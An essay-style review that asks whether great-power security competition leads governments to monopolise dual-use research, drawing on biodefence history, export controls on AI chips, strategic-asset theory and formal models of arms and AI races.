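# Whether security competition leads states to monopolise dual-use high-technology research

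## What it would mean for a state to monopolise research

Governments have at times moved research with both military and civilian uses into their own laboratories or put it under secrecy rules. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had asked the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. The agency also asked the companies to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The NSA has since disputed these reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

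The case fits a broader claim that rivalry between great powers leads governments to take control of research with military uses. On this account, competition for power gives a government a motive to control a line of research, either to deny the results to a rival or to be sure of having them itself. The government then chooses a form of control, ranging from building its own laboratories to regulating private ones or buying what they make. That control affects how openly scientists work, how fast the field moves and who holds the results.

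Any step in this chain can fail. A government may fear a rival but decide that private firms will make faster progress if left alone. Or it may take control and find that the field slows down. Even in wartime, when states put great effort into science, it is unclear whether research speeds up overall. In *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026) list computers and mass-produced penicillin among the advances that the Second World War accelerated. But they also quote Sir Henry Tizard, who had championed Britain's work on radar, as saying in 1948 that war stimulates certain branches of science while "on the whole the advance of knowledge is slowed".

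Theories of great-power rivalry mostly explain why states compete, which is only the first step in the argument that competition leads them to monopolise research. The political scientist John Mearsheimer is a realist, meaning that he explains what states do by their search for security and power. In *War and International Politics* (2025), he grants that rivalry has deep effects inside states, citing Charles Tilly's phrase "war makes the state, and the state makes war", but sets those effects aside because his subject is relations among states. One can accept his whole account of why states compete and still doubt that competition brings laboratories under government control.

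### Dual-use research

Dual-use research is research whose results serve both civilian and military or harmful purposes. This definition combines two ideas, military use and harmful misuse. The earliest use of the term that Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens found, from 1993, refers to products with legitimate uses that could also go into weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 the US National Research Council described dual-use technology, in the language of arms control, as civilian technology that also has military uses. The council's Fink Report of the same year used a broader definition, which the article *One Study, Two Paths* gives as research that somebody could misapply to do substantial damage to health, agriculture, the environment, the economy or national security.

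Military use and misuse overlap only partly. A better radar has a military use, but the government that orders it does not see that use as misuse. *One Study, Two Paths* includes the example of a 2005 paper on how an attacker could poison a milk supply, and such an attack would not require an army. The distinction matters to the claim that security competition leads states to monopolise research, because fear of misuse gives a government a reason to restrict research even when it has no rival.

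The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Gregory Koblentz, who wrote a book on biological weapons, prefers the word "multiuse" to "dual-use" because the same biotechnology has civilian, defensive and offensive applications. Separating defensive from offensive work is useful here because how much a foreign government has to fear from a laboratory depends a good deal on whether it can tell the two apart.

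### Rivalry and the security dilemma

Security competition is rivalry in which states seek power relative to one another because each fears what the others could do. In Mearsheimer's account, it arises because no world government protects states from one another and no state can be sure of another's future intentions. Because allies can become adversaries, as the United States and China did within five years of fighting Japan together in 1945, states prepare for war in peacetime.

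In a 2026 article, *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, which India's World summarises under the same title, Mearsheimer calls the search for security an enterprise "that never goes away". If security competition is constant, it cannot explain why governments control some fields of research and not others, or why they tighten control in one decade and relax it in the next. A year earlier, Mearsheimer had written that security competition between great powers was impossible from 1991 to about 2017, when the United States was the only great power. That version is easier to test, because if competition drives state control of research, that control should have loosened in those years.

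When a state tries to make itself safer, it can also make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates it with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies, whatever British ministers intended.

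Defensive laboratory research can alarm a rival, just as a naval build-up can. Suppose a government hears that a rival has altered a germ so that existing vaccines may fail against it. To find out whether its own vaccine still works, the government has to make the altered germ. Its scientists mean to protect people, but they now possess the germ they feared, and a foreign intelligence service can detect the germ more easily than their intentions. *Biological Threat Assessment* (Tucker 2004) describes a real plan of this kind, Project Jefferson, in which a US defence agency set out to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified.

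Tucker argues that states judge one another by capabilities because intentions are hard to read, and that secrecy makes the problem worse. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States tightened security at laboratories that held dangerous germs. The rules were meant to prevent theft, but they also made American defensive work harder for outsiders to see. Treaty law does little to help, since the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans offensive development but allows defensive work. Enemark (2006), in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, finds a wide grey area between the two. According to Malet (2012), states caught in the security dilemma increased their work on germs after the convention.

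Rivalry gives a government a reason to hide its research, and hiding it gives rivals a reason to compete harder. Finding fear and secrecy together in the historical record therefore does not show that the fear came first.

The security dilemma is more severe for some states than for others. For Jervis, this depends mainly on how much a state would lose by being exploited, which here means holding back while the other side goes ahead. Americans disagreed about the size of that loss when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". Both camps were considering the same rival, but rivalry alone could not settle how much harm coming second would do.

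### Three tests of monopoly

A government has a full monopoly on a line of research when only it may perform the research, decide what is published and decide who has access to the results, whether these are a pathogen, a machine or a trained AI model. The more of these it controls, the closer it is to a monopoly. Funding is not a criterion, because a grant alone does not turn a university laboratory into a government one. According to Tucker, for example, American biodefence spending drew in thousands of academic scientists after 2001.

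The organisation that performs research is often not the one that controls its publication. In a project called Clear Vision, the contractor Battelle Memorial Institute rebuilt and tested a small Soviet-designed bomb for spreading germs, working for the CIA. The government controlled publication, and the project stayed secret until the New York Times revealed it in September 2001.

State research can be fairly open. For about two decades after the United States joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, officials kept the threat studies of its Biological Defense Research Program unclassified and described them to Congress in detailed annual reports. Secrecy also does not prove that a government imposed it, since scientists may consider it themselves. *One Study, Two Paths* recounts that Leó Szilárd, who discovered the nuclear chain reaction, discussed with other physicists whether they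 should voluntarily keep their results secret.

Recent work on cryptography shows how hard the publication test can be to apply. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, openly published in July 2026, described new attacks on a digital signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher. In a December 2026 joint statement on further weaknesses, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods after "close consultation" with the government on what to disclose and when. It isn't clear whether the companies or the government made that decision. The companies may have had sufficient reason of their own, since the later findings concern cryptography that protects the internet, whereas the July attacks affected no system in use. But what they called consultation may also have been a government instruction.

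VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models and kept this heavier regulation out of public view. If so, the government has something like a veto over who may use products that private firms build and own.

### Monopoly at home and monopoly in the world

The three tests apply inside one country. A government can control all performance, publication and use of a line of research within its borders while foreign laboratories do the same work. Anthropic and OpenAI made this point about cryptography: "American labs are not the only research labs." They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

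The security dilemma suggests that a state's monopoly on research at home may make a worldwide monopoly less likely. When a state makes research in a field secret, its rivals can no longer check what it is doing, and they gain a reason to start their own programmes. The likely outcome is several national monopolies. Leaks also make a worldwide monopoly less likely. Tucker thinks trusted insiders are more dangerous than burglars, partly because a researcher can carry a culture out of the building in a small plastic vial.

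A company, rather than a state, could also hold a world monopoly, at least for a while. It could be ahead of everyone else without its own government having any say in how it uses that lead.

### What would count against the claim

Intense rivalry with no move towards state control would be the clearest evidence against the claim that security competition leads states to monopolise research. Quantum computing looks like such a case for now. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens describe it as one of a few technologies that governments see as crucial at the national level, and British and American security agencies monitor it closely, yet private companies are among its main developers. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military, has committed $1 billion to an initiative to find out which type of quantum computer can do work on a useful scale by 2033. Most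 of the leading companies receive money from the initiative but remain private companies.

The most important evidence on whether security competition leads states to monopolise research comes from cases in which the military value was already clear and the rivalry already intense. In other cases, a defender of the claim can reply that it is too early to judge, and that control will follow once the technology matters to armies. That may be right, but if the same reply is available for every field at every date, no evidence could refute the claim.

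Governments have also made concessions during rivalries. In November 1969, during the Cold War, President Nixon renounced the American offensive biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, though he continued defensive research.

If a state took control of research without facing a rival, that would weaken the claim in a different way, by showing that other motives are enough. Safety is one such motive. In 1994 Boston's public health commission banned recombinant DNA research in the city's maximum-containment laboratories. Many countries also forbid human cloning on moral grounds. Economic motives are harder to separate from security. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens point to Britain's Fusion Doctrine, under which officials treat security and prosperity as a single concern, so a minister who took over a laboratory could truthfully give either reason.

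When a state's motives for secrecy are unclear, timing can help identify them. If great-power rivalry drives secrecy, American biodefence research should have been most closed during the Cold War and more open afterwards. In Tucker's account, nearly the opposite happened. The open reporting to Congress began in the 1970s, during the Cold War. Secret threat studies that went beyond the old limits came in the late 1990s, when the United States had no great-power rival and its officials had begun to worry about terrorists. However, this is one programme in one country, and any undiscovered secret studies from the 1980s would change this timeline.

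## Why rivalry gives governments a motive for control

A government that fears a rival has to decide which research to worry about, because almost every technology has some military use and no government could take charge of them all. Ding and Dafoe (2021) offer a way to choose in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*. They call an asset strategic if it has large effects on national rivalry that private firms and individual military services ignore when left to themselves. Assets include goods such as oil as well as technologies.

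The theory is advice to governments rather than a forecast of what they will do, so it explains a motive for control only where officials reason roughly as Ding and Dafoe recommend. Officials often did not reason this way in the American history that Ding and Dafoe examine.

### What makes an asset strategic

Ding and Dafoe put their theory into a short formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

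Importance is an asset's military or economic usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. For example, a firm that pays for basic research bears the whole cost while other firms get much of the benefit, so it does less research than the country would want. "Nationalisation" here means the degree to which the externality helps or harms one nation relative to its rivals, not government ownership.

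Because the factors multiply, a score near zero on any of them brings the overall score near zero. The M240 machine gun is essential to an infantry platoon, but most countries can easily build or buy one, so it creates no externality large enough to concern a government. A brewing technique that takes years to master might keep competitors out of the market, but beer does not affect the balance of power. ITER, a fusion experiment run by 35 nations, is important and far too expensive for a single firm, but its results will go to many countries.

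Ding and Dafoe say in a footnote that even nuclear weapons may score low on externality if states already take all their effects into account. A high score therefore indicates effects that a government has not yet dealt with, and the score may fall once it has. This makes the theory hard to test by checking whether governments own the highest-scoring assets.

The externality can take several forms. In one, which Ding and Dafoe call the cumulative logic, an early lead reinforces itself because experience, scale or high entry costs keep others out. Their example is aircraft engines since 1945. Despite government support, Chinese defence firms still trailed the leading producers in 2021, because engines are expensive to develop and the skills take a long time to acquire.

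The infrastructure logic applies to assets whose benefits spread through a whole economy or military. American railways between 1850 and 1890 let workers move, factories grow and fresh food travel long distances, and the railway companies collected only part of the gain. Radar is a military example. Germany had an early lead over Britain, but its navy did not share its radar work with its air force. When British bombers raided Germany two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off to intercept them. Britain, meanwhile, had built radar into a working air defence system.

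Under the dependency logic, the danger is that an enemy can cut off supply. Germany needed nitrates for explosives in the First World War, and Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's supply. The British naval blockade stopped the shipments, and Germany might have lost much sooner if it had not developed synthetic nitrogen.

Government ownership is not the obvious remedy for any of these problems. State money can help a firm meet high entry costs, common standards can spread a shared technology, and a second supplier or a substitute can end a dependency. In 1988 the American company Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fibre that missile and rocket makers needed, announced that it was closing. Officials had overlooked the risk, but the government and the aerospace industry negotiated a deal to keep the company open.

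### The theory applied to biology, software and AI

From 1980 onwards, recombinant DNA technology, which joins genetic material from different organisms, scores positively on every factor in Ding and Dafoe's scheme. It is important because drug makers, farmers and chemical companies can all use it. It has an externality because a firm that develops a method for making a drug does not capture the method's value to agriculture. The positive score on the national factor is the least secure, since Ding and Dafoe also say that basic advances in medicine spread easily to rival countries. They argue that the benefits of many such technologies still cluster near where the technologies began.

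Around 1990, four influential American reports listed biotechnology as critical, mostly with medicine in mind, but did not address whether existing federal funding was enough. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, did examine funding. Even though biotechnology passes every part of the test, the office's advice was to redirect a subsidy. It recommended that Congress consider moving money from basic biomedical research, where private efforts were doing well, to uses such as farming and waste management.

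The same factors lead to a different result for a dangerous germ. Its escape from a laboratory would harm people who had no say in the experiment, which is a large externality. But an epidemic would cross borders, so the harm would not favour one nation over another. The case for controlling the laboratory therefore rests on safety. Rivalry becomes a strong reason only if one side could use the germ while protecting its own people.

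The Pentagon's attempt to standardise military software shows how government intervention can go wrong. By the mid-1980s American weapons systems used some 400 programming languages and variations. Everyone agreed that software mattered, but each service chose languages that suited its own weapons and ignored the benefit of a common standard. The Pentagon responded by creating its own standard language, Ada. The office responsible for promoting it never had more than $7 million a year, and the Air Force sent nobody to a conference on standardisation. Ada also cut military programmers off from commercial software, which was improving faster. One Pentagon executive later admitted that adopting any existing language would have worked better.

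An offensive cyber capability, such as knowledge of a hidden flaw in widely used software, raises a different problem. The finder bears little of the loss that an attack would cause, but whether this externality is national depends on what the finder does next. If the finder reports the flaw and companies repair it, users in every country gain. If a government keeps it secret, only that government can exploit it until someone else finds it. Because the advantage over rivals comes from secrecy, a government has a strong motive to control publication and a much weaker one to run the laboratory.

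For AI, Ding and Dafoe emphasise the infrastructure logic most. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to benefit most industries, and argue that private investors will invest too little because they will capture too little of the gain. That argument is weaker if investors fund the work anyway, as they have for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Some economists had raised the same doubt about semiconductors.

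The other logics support different policies. In 2021, American firms held about half the world market for the equipment that makes computer chips, so the United States could hurt China by refusing to sell. But firms in this industry use revenue from sales to stay ahead, and European and Japanese competitors could take the Chinese business. Ding and Dafoe doubt that anyone can keep a large lead for long in military uses that build on open civilian research, such as image recognition. They cite a proposal that the Pentagon bring its software work closer to that of private companies.

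A government that followed this theory would leave most research to firms and universities, and pay for some of it. It would usually want the results published, at least at home, because an infrastructure technology is worth more when more people use it. It would intervene most to control access, by limiting exports to rivals and securing its own supplies.

Ding and Dafoe's main evidence is the American rivalry with Japan in the 1980s and early 1990s, which they offer as an illustration rather than proof. Officials, academics and industry groups produced dozens of lists of critical technologies. A later review judged that these lists had "little formal effect" on federal technology policy, which counts somewhat against the idea that rivalry leads to state control. However, Japan was an American ally, so the episode is better evidence about economic rivalry than about fear of attack. Ding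 and Dafoe also warn that labelling something "strategic" does not by itself justify government intervention, because officials who pick winners can waste more than they save.

### When rivals cannot tell civilian from military research

Dual-use research makes the security dilemma worse because a foreign government cannot easily see which use the other side intends. The size of this effect depends partly on distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. Battleships have heavy guns and armour that merchant ships lack, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could work without inspectors. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside to check how it is being used.

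It also matters how deeply a technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. States accepted inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 partly because nuclear work is separate from most other activities, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or its car industry.

Arms control agreements are hardest to reach when a technology is widely used and its military uses are difficult to distinguish from its civilian ones. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and the Soviets wanted any ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Inspections might have shown what a spacecraft was for, but the Americans feared that they would also expose secrets about other military and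 commercial satellites. Biotechnology and cyber weapons pose the same two problems. AI probably does too, since an inspector might have to examine a system's inner workings to learn its purpose, and the owner would have good reason to refuse.

Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 a proposed freeze on ballistic missiles failed in large part because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos and launched larger rockets into space from well-known sites. The Americans could tell them apart without inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

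A government that cannot check a rival's intentions may start similar research, cut off the rival's supplies or threaten sabotage, but none of these requires it to take over its own country's laboratories. Some of the technologies that worry rivals most are also among the hardest to monopolise, because they are so widely used. To control everyone who does advanced biology, for example, a government would have to police much of the drug industry and a good part of farming.

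Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that rivals look at a country's political and economic system as well as its technology. If private firms must serve the state, or if civilian and military industries work closely together, foreigners have more reason to think that civilian research will reach the army.

Kot's evidence is the history of American export controls on China. From the 1990s the United States approved sales of dual-use goods to civilian users in China and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen its military. This policy worked only as long as officials could tell these two kinds of sale apart. As the Chinese government drew companies and the armed forces closer together, officials increasingly found that they could not, and they moved towards limits on the whole country, notably the restrictions of 7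 October 2022 on advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

Kot cautions that this is a single case. Some analysts also believed that the military reasons were too slight to explain the rules and that Washington wanted to hold back China's economy. American officials denied it.

If Kot is right, state control is partly a cause of rivalry, because American fear grew when the Chinese state tightened its hold on companies. A government that understood this would have a reason to keep its own firms visibly independent. By the three tests, the American response was narrow. It gave Washington more say over who could buy chips and chip-making equipment, but private companies still designed and made them.

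### Government influence through private firms

The political scientist Linda Weiss agrees that rivalry draws the state into research, but she describes something quite different from a monopoly. *America Inc.?* (Weiss, 2014) attributes American innovation to what she calls the national security state, a set of agencies, programmes and public-private hybrids that grew up around permanent preparation for war. In the review *America Inc?*, Dostal (2014) writes that Weiss sees the United States as a "hybrid state" and not a liberal market economy.

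Weiss calls the relationship between agencies and firms "governed interdependence". According to the historian Alex Roland's review of *America Inc.?*, it developed gradually out of the simple contracts of the Second World War. IBM developed its computer skills while working on SAGE, an early-warning radar system for the Defense Department. The software behind Google Earth came out of research supported by In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that gets most of its money from the CIA. The government put a research campus of the National Cancer Institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where its scientists could work with the Army's institute for infectious diseases.

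In these cases agencies wanted the technology to succeed commercially. They could then buy it off the shelf, more cheaply and reliably than by special order. Under this arrangement private firms do much of the research, and the government cannot keep all of it secret because the firms need to sell a product. The government gets access as an early backer or a large customer, but others can buy the product too. It also keeps the help of experts whom tighter control might drive away. This trade-off between competence and control affects many of these choices.

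In a later article, *Re-emergence of Great Power Conflict and US Economic Statecraft* (2021), Weiss argues that the American focus on technological superiority began to weaken during almost two decades of dealing with "asymmetric threats", and that China's rise revived it. This timing roughly fits the gap in great-power competition that Mearsheimer sees after 1991. Her account is good support for the idea that rivalry increases government involvement in research, though the involvement she describes falls well short of a monopoly.

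Weiss defines the national security state so broadly that it would be hard to find a major American technology that owed nothing to it. Her definition includes the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Small Business Administration, as well as the Pentagon and the CIA. A public-private hybrid can also leave the government in firm control of what matters, as it did in Battelle's secret work for the CIA.

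### External threat as a spur to innovation

Mark Zachary Taylor, also a political scientist, thinks that foreign threats make countries more innovative in general. New technology creates losers as well as winners, and the losers use politics to slow it down. He argues that a government will override them when it fears foreign enemies more than trouble at home. Georgia Tech, where he teaches, calls this theory "creative insecurity".

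The threat need not lead to weapons research. In *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?*, Taylor (2018) describes a military route and an economic one. A country on the military route learns to make its own arms. On the economic route, it sells advanced goods abroad to pay for strategic imports, or learns to make the goods it would otherwise import. The countries he lists as rising fastest in science and technology since 1970 include Taiwan, Israel and South Korea, which all had dangerous neighbours, but also Finland and Singapore.

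Taylor compared countries' innovation between 1975 and 1995 with their involvement in conflicts, on a scale running from no conflict, through threats and displays of force, to war. Higher levels of threat went with more innovation. But none of the correlations is above 0.35, so no single level of conflict accounts for more than about an eighth of the differences in innovation between countries. He also scored more than thirty countries on whether foreign threats outweighed domestic tensions, and compared the scores with innovation from 1970 to 2010. The score draws on strikes, inequality and imports of food and energy as well as past wars, so it is a loose measure of security competition.

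Taylor found that good institutions at home did not fully explain success in innovation. Twenty countries with strong, lasting democracies, including India, Spain and Norway, were not top innovators. Successful countries also needed contacts abroad, such as students in foreign universities, visits to foreign factories and joint research projects, because much technical skill passes only from person to person.

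On the three tests, this points away from monopoly. A threatened state that needs foreign teachers and investors has reason to let many organisations do research, share much of it and accept that others will have access too. But Taylor measures innovation largely by patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them, and patents are public. Research that a government had moved into secret laboratories would barely appear in his data. His figures can show that threatened countries produce more open research, but not whether they also do more in secret.

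### Race talk as an argument for deregulation

Rivalry might even reduce government control. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a belief among policymakers that a country must give up AI safety rules to stay ahead of its rivals. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". If every country makes it, they all end up with dangerous technology and weak rules.

Officials and companies often argue this way. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The next month OpenAI warned the US government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by individual American states, which did not become law. Its supporters said that without the ban the country would lose to China.

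Abiri thinks the belief is mistaken even on its own terms. A lead in AI does not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. Rules do not necessarily slow companies down, because clear ones reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. Weaker oversight also makes it easier for others to use AI for propaganda or to develop biological weapons. These are reasons not to deregulate, but they do not show how far talk of a race has changed policy. Companies that dislike regulation would probably oppose it even without a Chinese rival, which may only have given them a better argument.

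If race talk does have this effect, private companies will do the research and decide what to publish and whom to serve, which is the opposite of a state monopoly on all three tests. But safety rules are only one kind of government control. While American officials spoke against regulating AI companies, they kept strict limits on selling advanced chips to China. The proposed ban would have taken power from the individual states and left the federal government free to act, and VandeHei reports that it has since acted on several AI models.

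## What models of technology races predict

Calling a competition a race implies a prediction about how the rivals will behave, and scholars have tried to express such predictions mathematically since the First World War. Their models cover how fast rivals arm, when they take risks with a new technology and what happens when there are fewer of them. The number of rivals matters for state control because a government that takes over a field may replace several competing laboratories with one.

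### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and a Quaker, began work on the best-known model of an arms race while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. It consists of two equations:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Here x and y are the arms levels of two nations, and dx/dt and dy/dt are their rates of change. The defence coefficients k and l measure how strongly each nation reacts to the other's arms, while α and β measure the fatigue and expense to each nation of keeping up its own arms. The constants g and h represent each nation's grievances, and are positive if it is dissatisfied and negative if it is content.

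The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* show that the outcome depends on whether fear or fatigue is stronger. If fatigue is stronger (αβ > kl), both nations settle at a fixed level of arms. If fear is stronger (αβ < kl), a balance point still exists, but a small departure from it grows.

If k and l are 1, α and β are 1.5, and both grievances are 3, the race is stable because αβ (2.25) is greater than kl (1). Each nation settles at 6 units of arms, where fear adds 6 units a year, grievance adds 3 and fatigue removes 9. If both nations start with 10 units, they disarm towards 6. If k and l are instead 1.5 and α and β are 1, two nations that start with no arms will have about 67 units each after five years and about 885 after ten.

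Even contented nations can race if they start with enough arms. With the same strong reactions and grievances of −3, the two nations disarm if they start with 5 units each, but they race if they start with 7. Richardson thought that much of what people blame as aggressive intentions "is really only defensiveness", and his equations model this security dilemma.

Richardson tested the model on defence budgets from 1909 to 1913, counting France and Russia as one nation and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. Their combined spending rose from £199 million to £289 million, and it grew faster the larger it became, as the model predicts for an unstable race. The model fit very closely, but on only four data points. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that domestic causes, such as pressure from arms makers, could have produced the same growth. Later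 studies found little evidence that stable equations of this kind describe real rivals. India and Pakistan seemed to fit for 35 years, until about the time both acquired nuclear weapons.

Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Nobody in the equations weighs up choices, and a nation can only build more or less of what it already has.

### Racing to the Precipice

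In later models, competitors choose between speed and safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, though they say the model fits any race with a large prize for finishing first.

Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called μ. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions hold a team back, so its score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its technology works rather than causing a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

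In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Cutting safety a little makes a team more likely to win, but also makes its win more likely to end in disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

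What the teams choose depends on what they know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the winner's safety is its lead over the second team divided by e.

In each case the safety level cannot go above 1. With full information, an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leading team chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If it chose a higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to win.

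If two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5 know nothing, each chooses a safety level of 1.5/2, or 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. The table shows the chance of disaster in this and other cases, calculated from the paper's equations with μ at 1.5 and averaged over all possible capabilities.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
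|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 25% | 52% | 48% |
| 4 | 1 | 63% | 70% | 70% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all these cases. Additional teams can make it less dangerous when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

Information about teams' strength also raises the risk. Teams that know they are weak cut safety to compensate, and leaders that see a close rival cut safety to stay ahead. Whether the risk is higher when teams know every team's strength or only their own depends partly on enmity, as the first two rows show.

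Nobody can measure μ or enmity in a real race, so the percentages are useful only for comparing one case with another. The model also leaves out luck, since the highest score always wins.

### When a laggard takes risks

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, turn the teams into two states and add luck. If a and b are the two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

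exp(m·a) / (exp(m·a) + exp(m·b))

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead affects the chance of winning. A state that is ahead by 0.5 wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 99 per cent of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the effect of luck disappears and the model gives the same result as that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting safety. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. When states can see each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety sharply if they find they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, full information is more dangerous than private information only if decisiveness (m) is above about 6.

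How a lagging state behaves depends on whether states know each other's capabilities. If capabilities are secret, a state that knows it is weak takes more risk than a strong one. If they are public, a state that is far behind mostly gives up, while one that is close behind takes risks and pushes the leader to do the same.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the secret case with long-range missiles. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production and offered no proof of their claims. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States rapidly built more missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example fits the model's account of secrecy, but it concerns how many missiles the Americans built and does not show that they cut back on safety.

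In both models a state makes a single decision. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) lets states wait and learn. Each of two states has one of three levels of knowledge, and in every period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It can deploy the most powerful version of the technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. At the third level of knowledge the risk disappears, so a state can gain by waiting. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces a state's utility by the enmity e, which is less than 1.

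Suppose the leader is at the second level and the laggard at the first. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the laggard runs an 11 per cent risk of disaster each time it deploys its crude version. If it waited until it reached the second level, it could deploy something equally capable at a risk of 1 per cent, but the leader may win in the meantime. In equilibrium, the laggard deploys the crude version if enmity is high and that version has a good chance of winning, and waits if either is low enough.

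Under high enmity, a close race can be safer than one with a capable laggard. This seems to contradict Emery-Xu and colleagues, who find that when capabilities are public, a close race is the dangerous one. The results differ because a state with only one chance to win will cut safety against a close rival, whereas a state that expects to learn more over time can hold back.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, they hold back while one of them leads, and deploy only the safer version if they draw level. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both states to use the powerful version, raising the overall chance of disaster. When several equilibria exist,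 the paper reports the least dangerous one, so its results apply to states that manage to coordinate.

### Merging laboratories at home

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which a government could do by combining its country's laboratories into one project. For two countries with two laboratories each, an enmity of 0.5 and full information, the table shows a 48 per cent chance of disaster. If each country merges its laboratories and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 30 per cent.

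But a merger could also intensify the race with other countries. A government project may look more like a weapons programme than a company does, which may make each side fear defeat more. If enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the merger raises the chance of disaster from 48 to 52 per cent with full information, lowers it only from 52 to 50 per cent with private information, and leaves it at 25 per cent with no information. The last figure doesn't change because it depends only on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, and enmity doubles while the number of teams halves.

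This comparison is crude because the model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, while two companies in one country probably fear each other less than they fear a foreign army. It also leaves out who is ahead. With full information, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the nearest rival. Suppose one country has the two best laboratories, with capabilities of 1.2 and 1.1, and the best foreign laboratory is at 0.6. At an enmity of 1, merging the first two raises the leader's safety from 0.1 to 0.6, even if the merged project is no more capable than its better half. If the foreign laboratory is also at 1.1, the merger changes nothing. The case for merging is therefore strongest for a country whose main competition is domestic, though that country also has the least reason to fear a foreign rival.

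Companies can also stop racing without merging. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. In the model, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research lengthens this to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from another group's scenario, not from measurements, but the comparison shows that a rule binding every company can have the same effect as a merger while the companies stay private.

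One company's restraint achieves much less, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. A rule that binds only one country's companies may have the same problem if they have strong competitors abroad.

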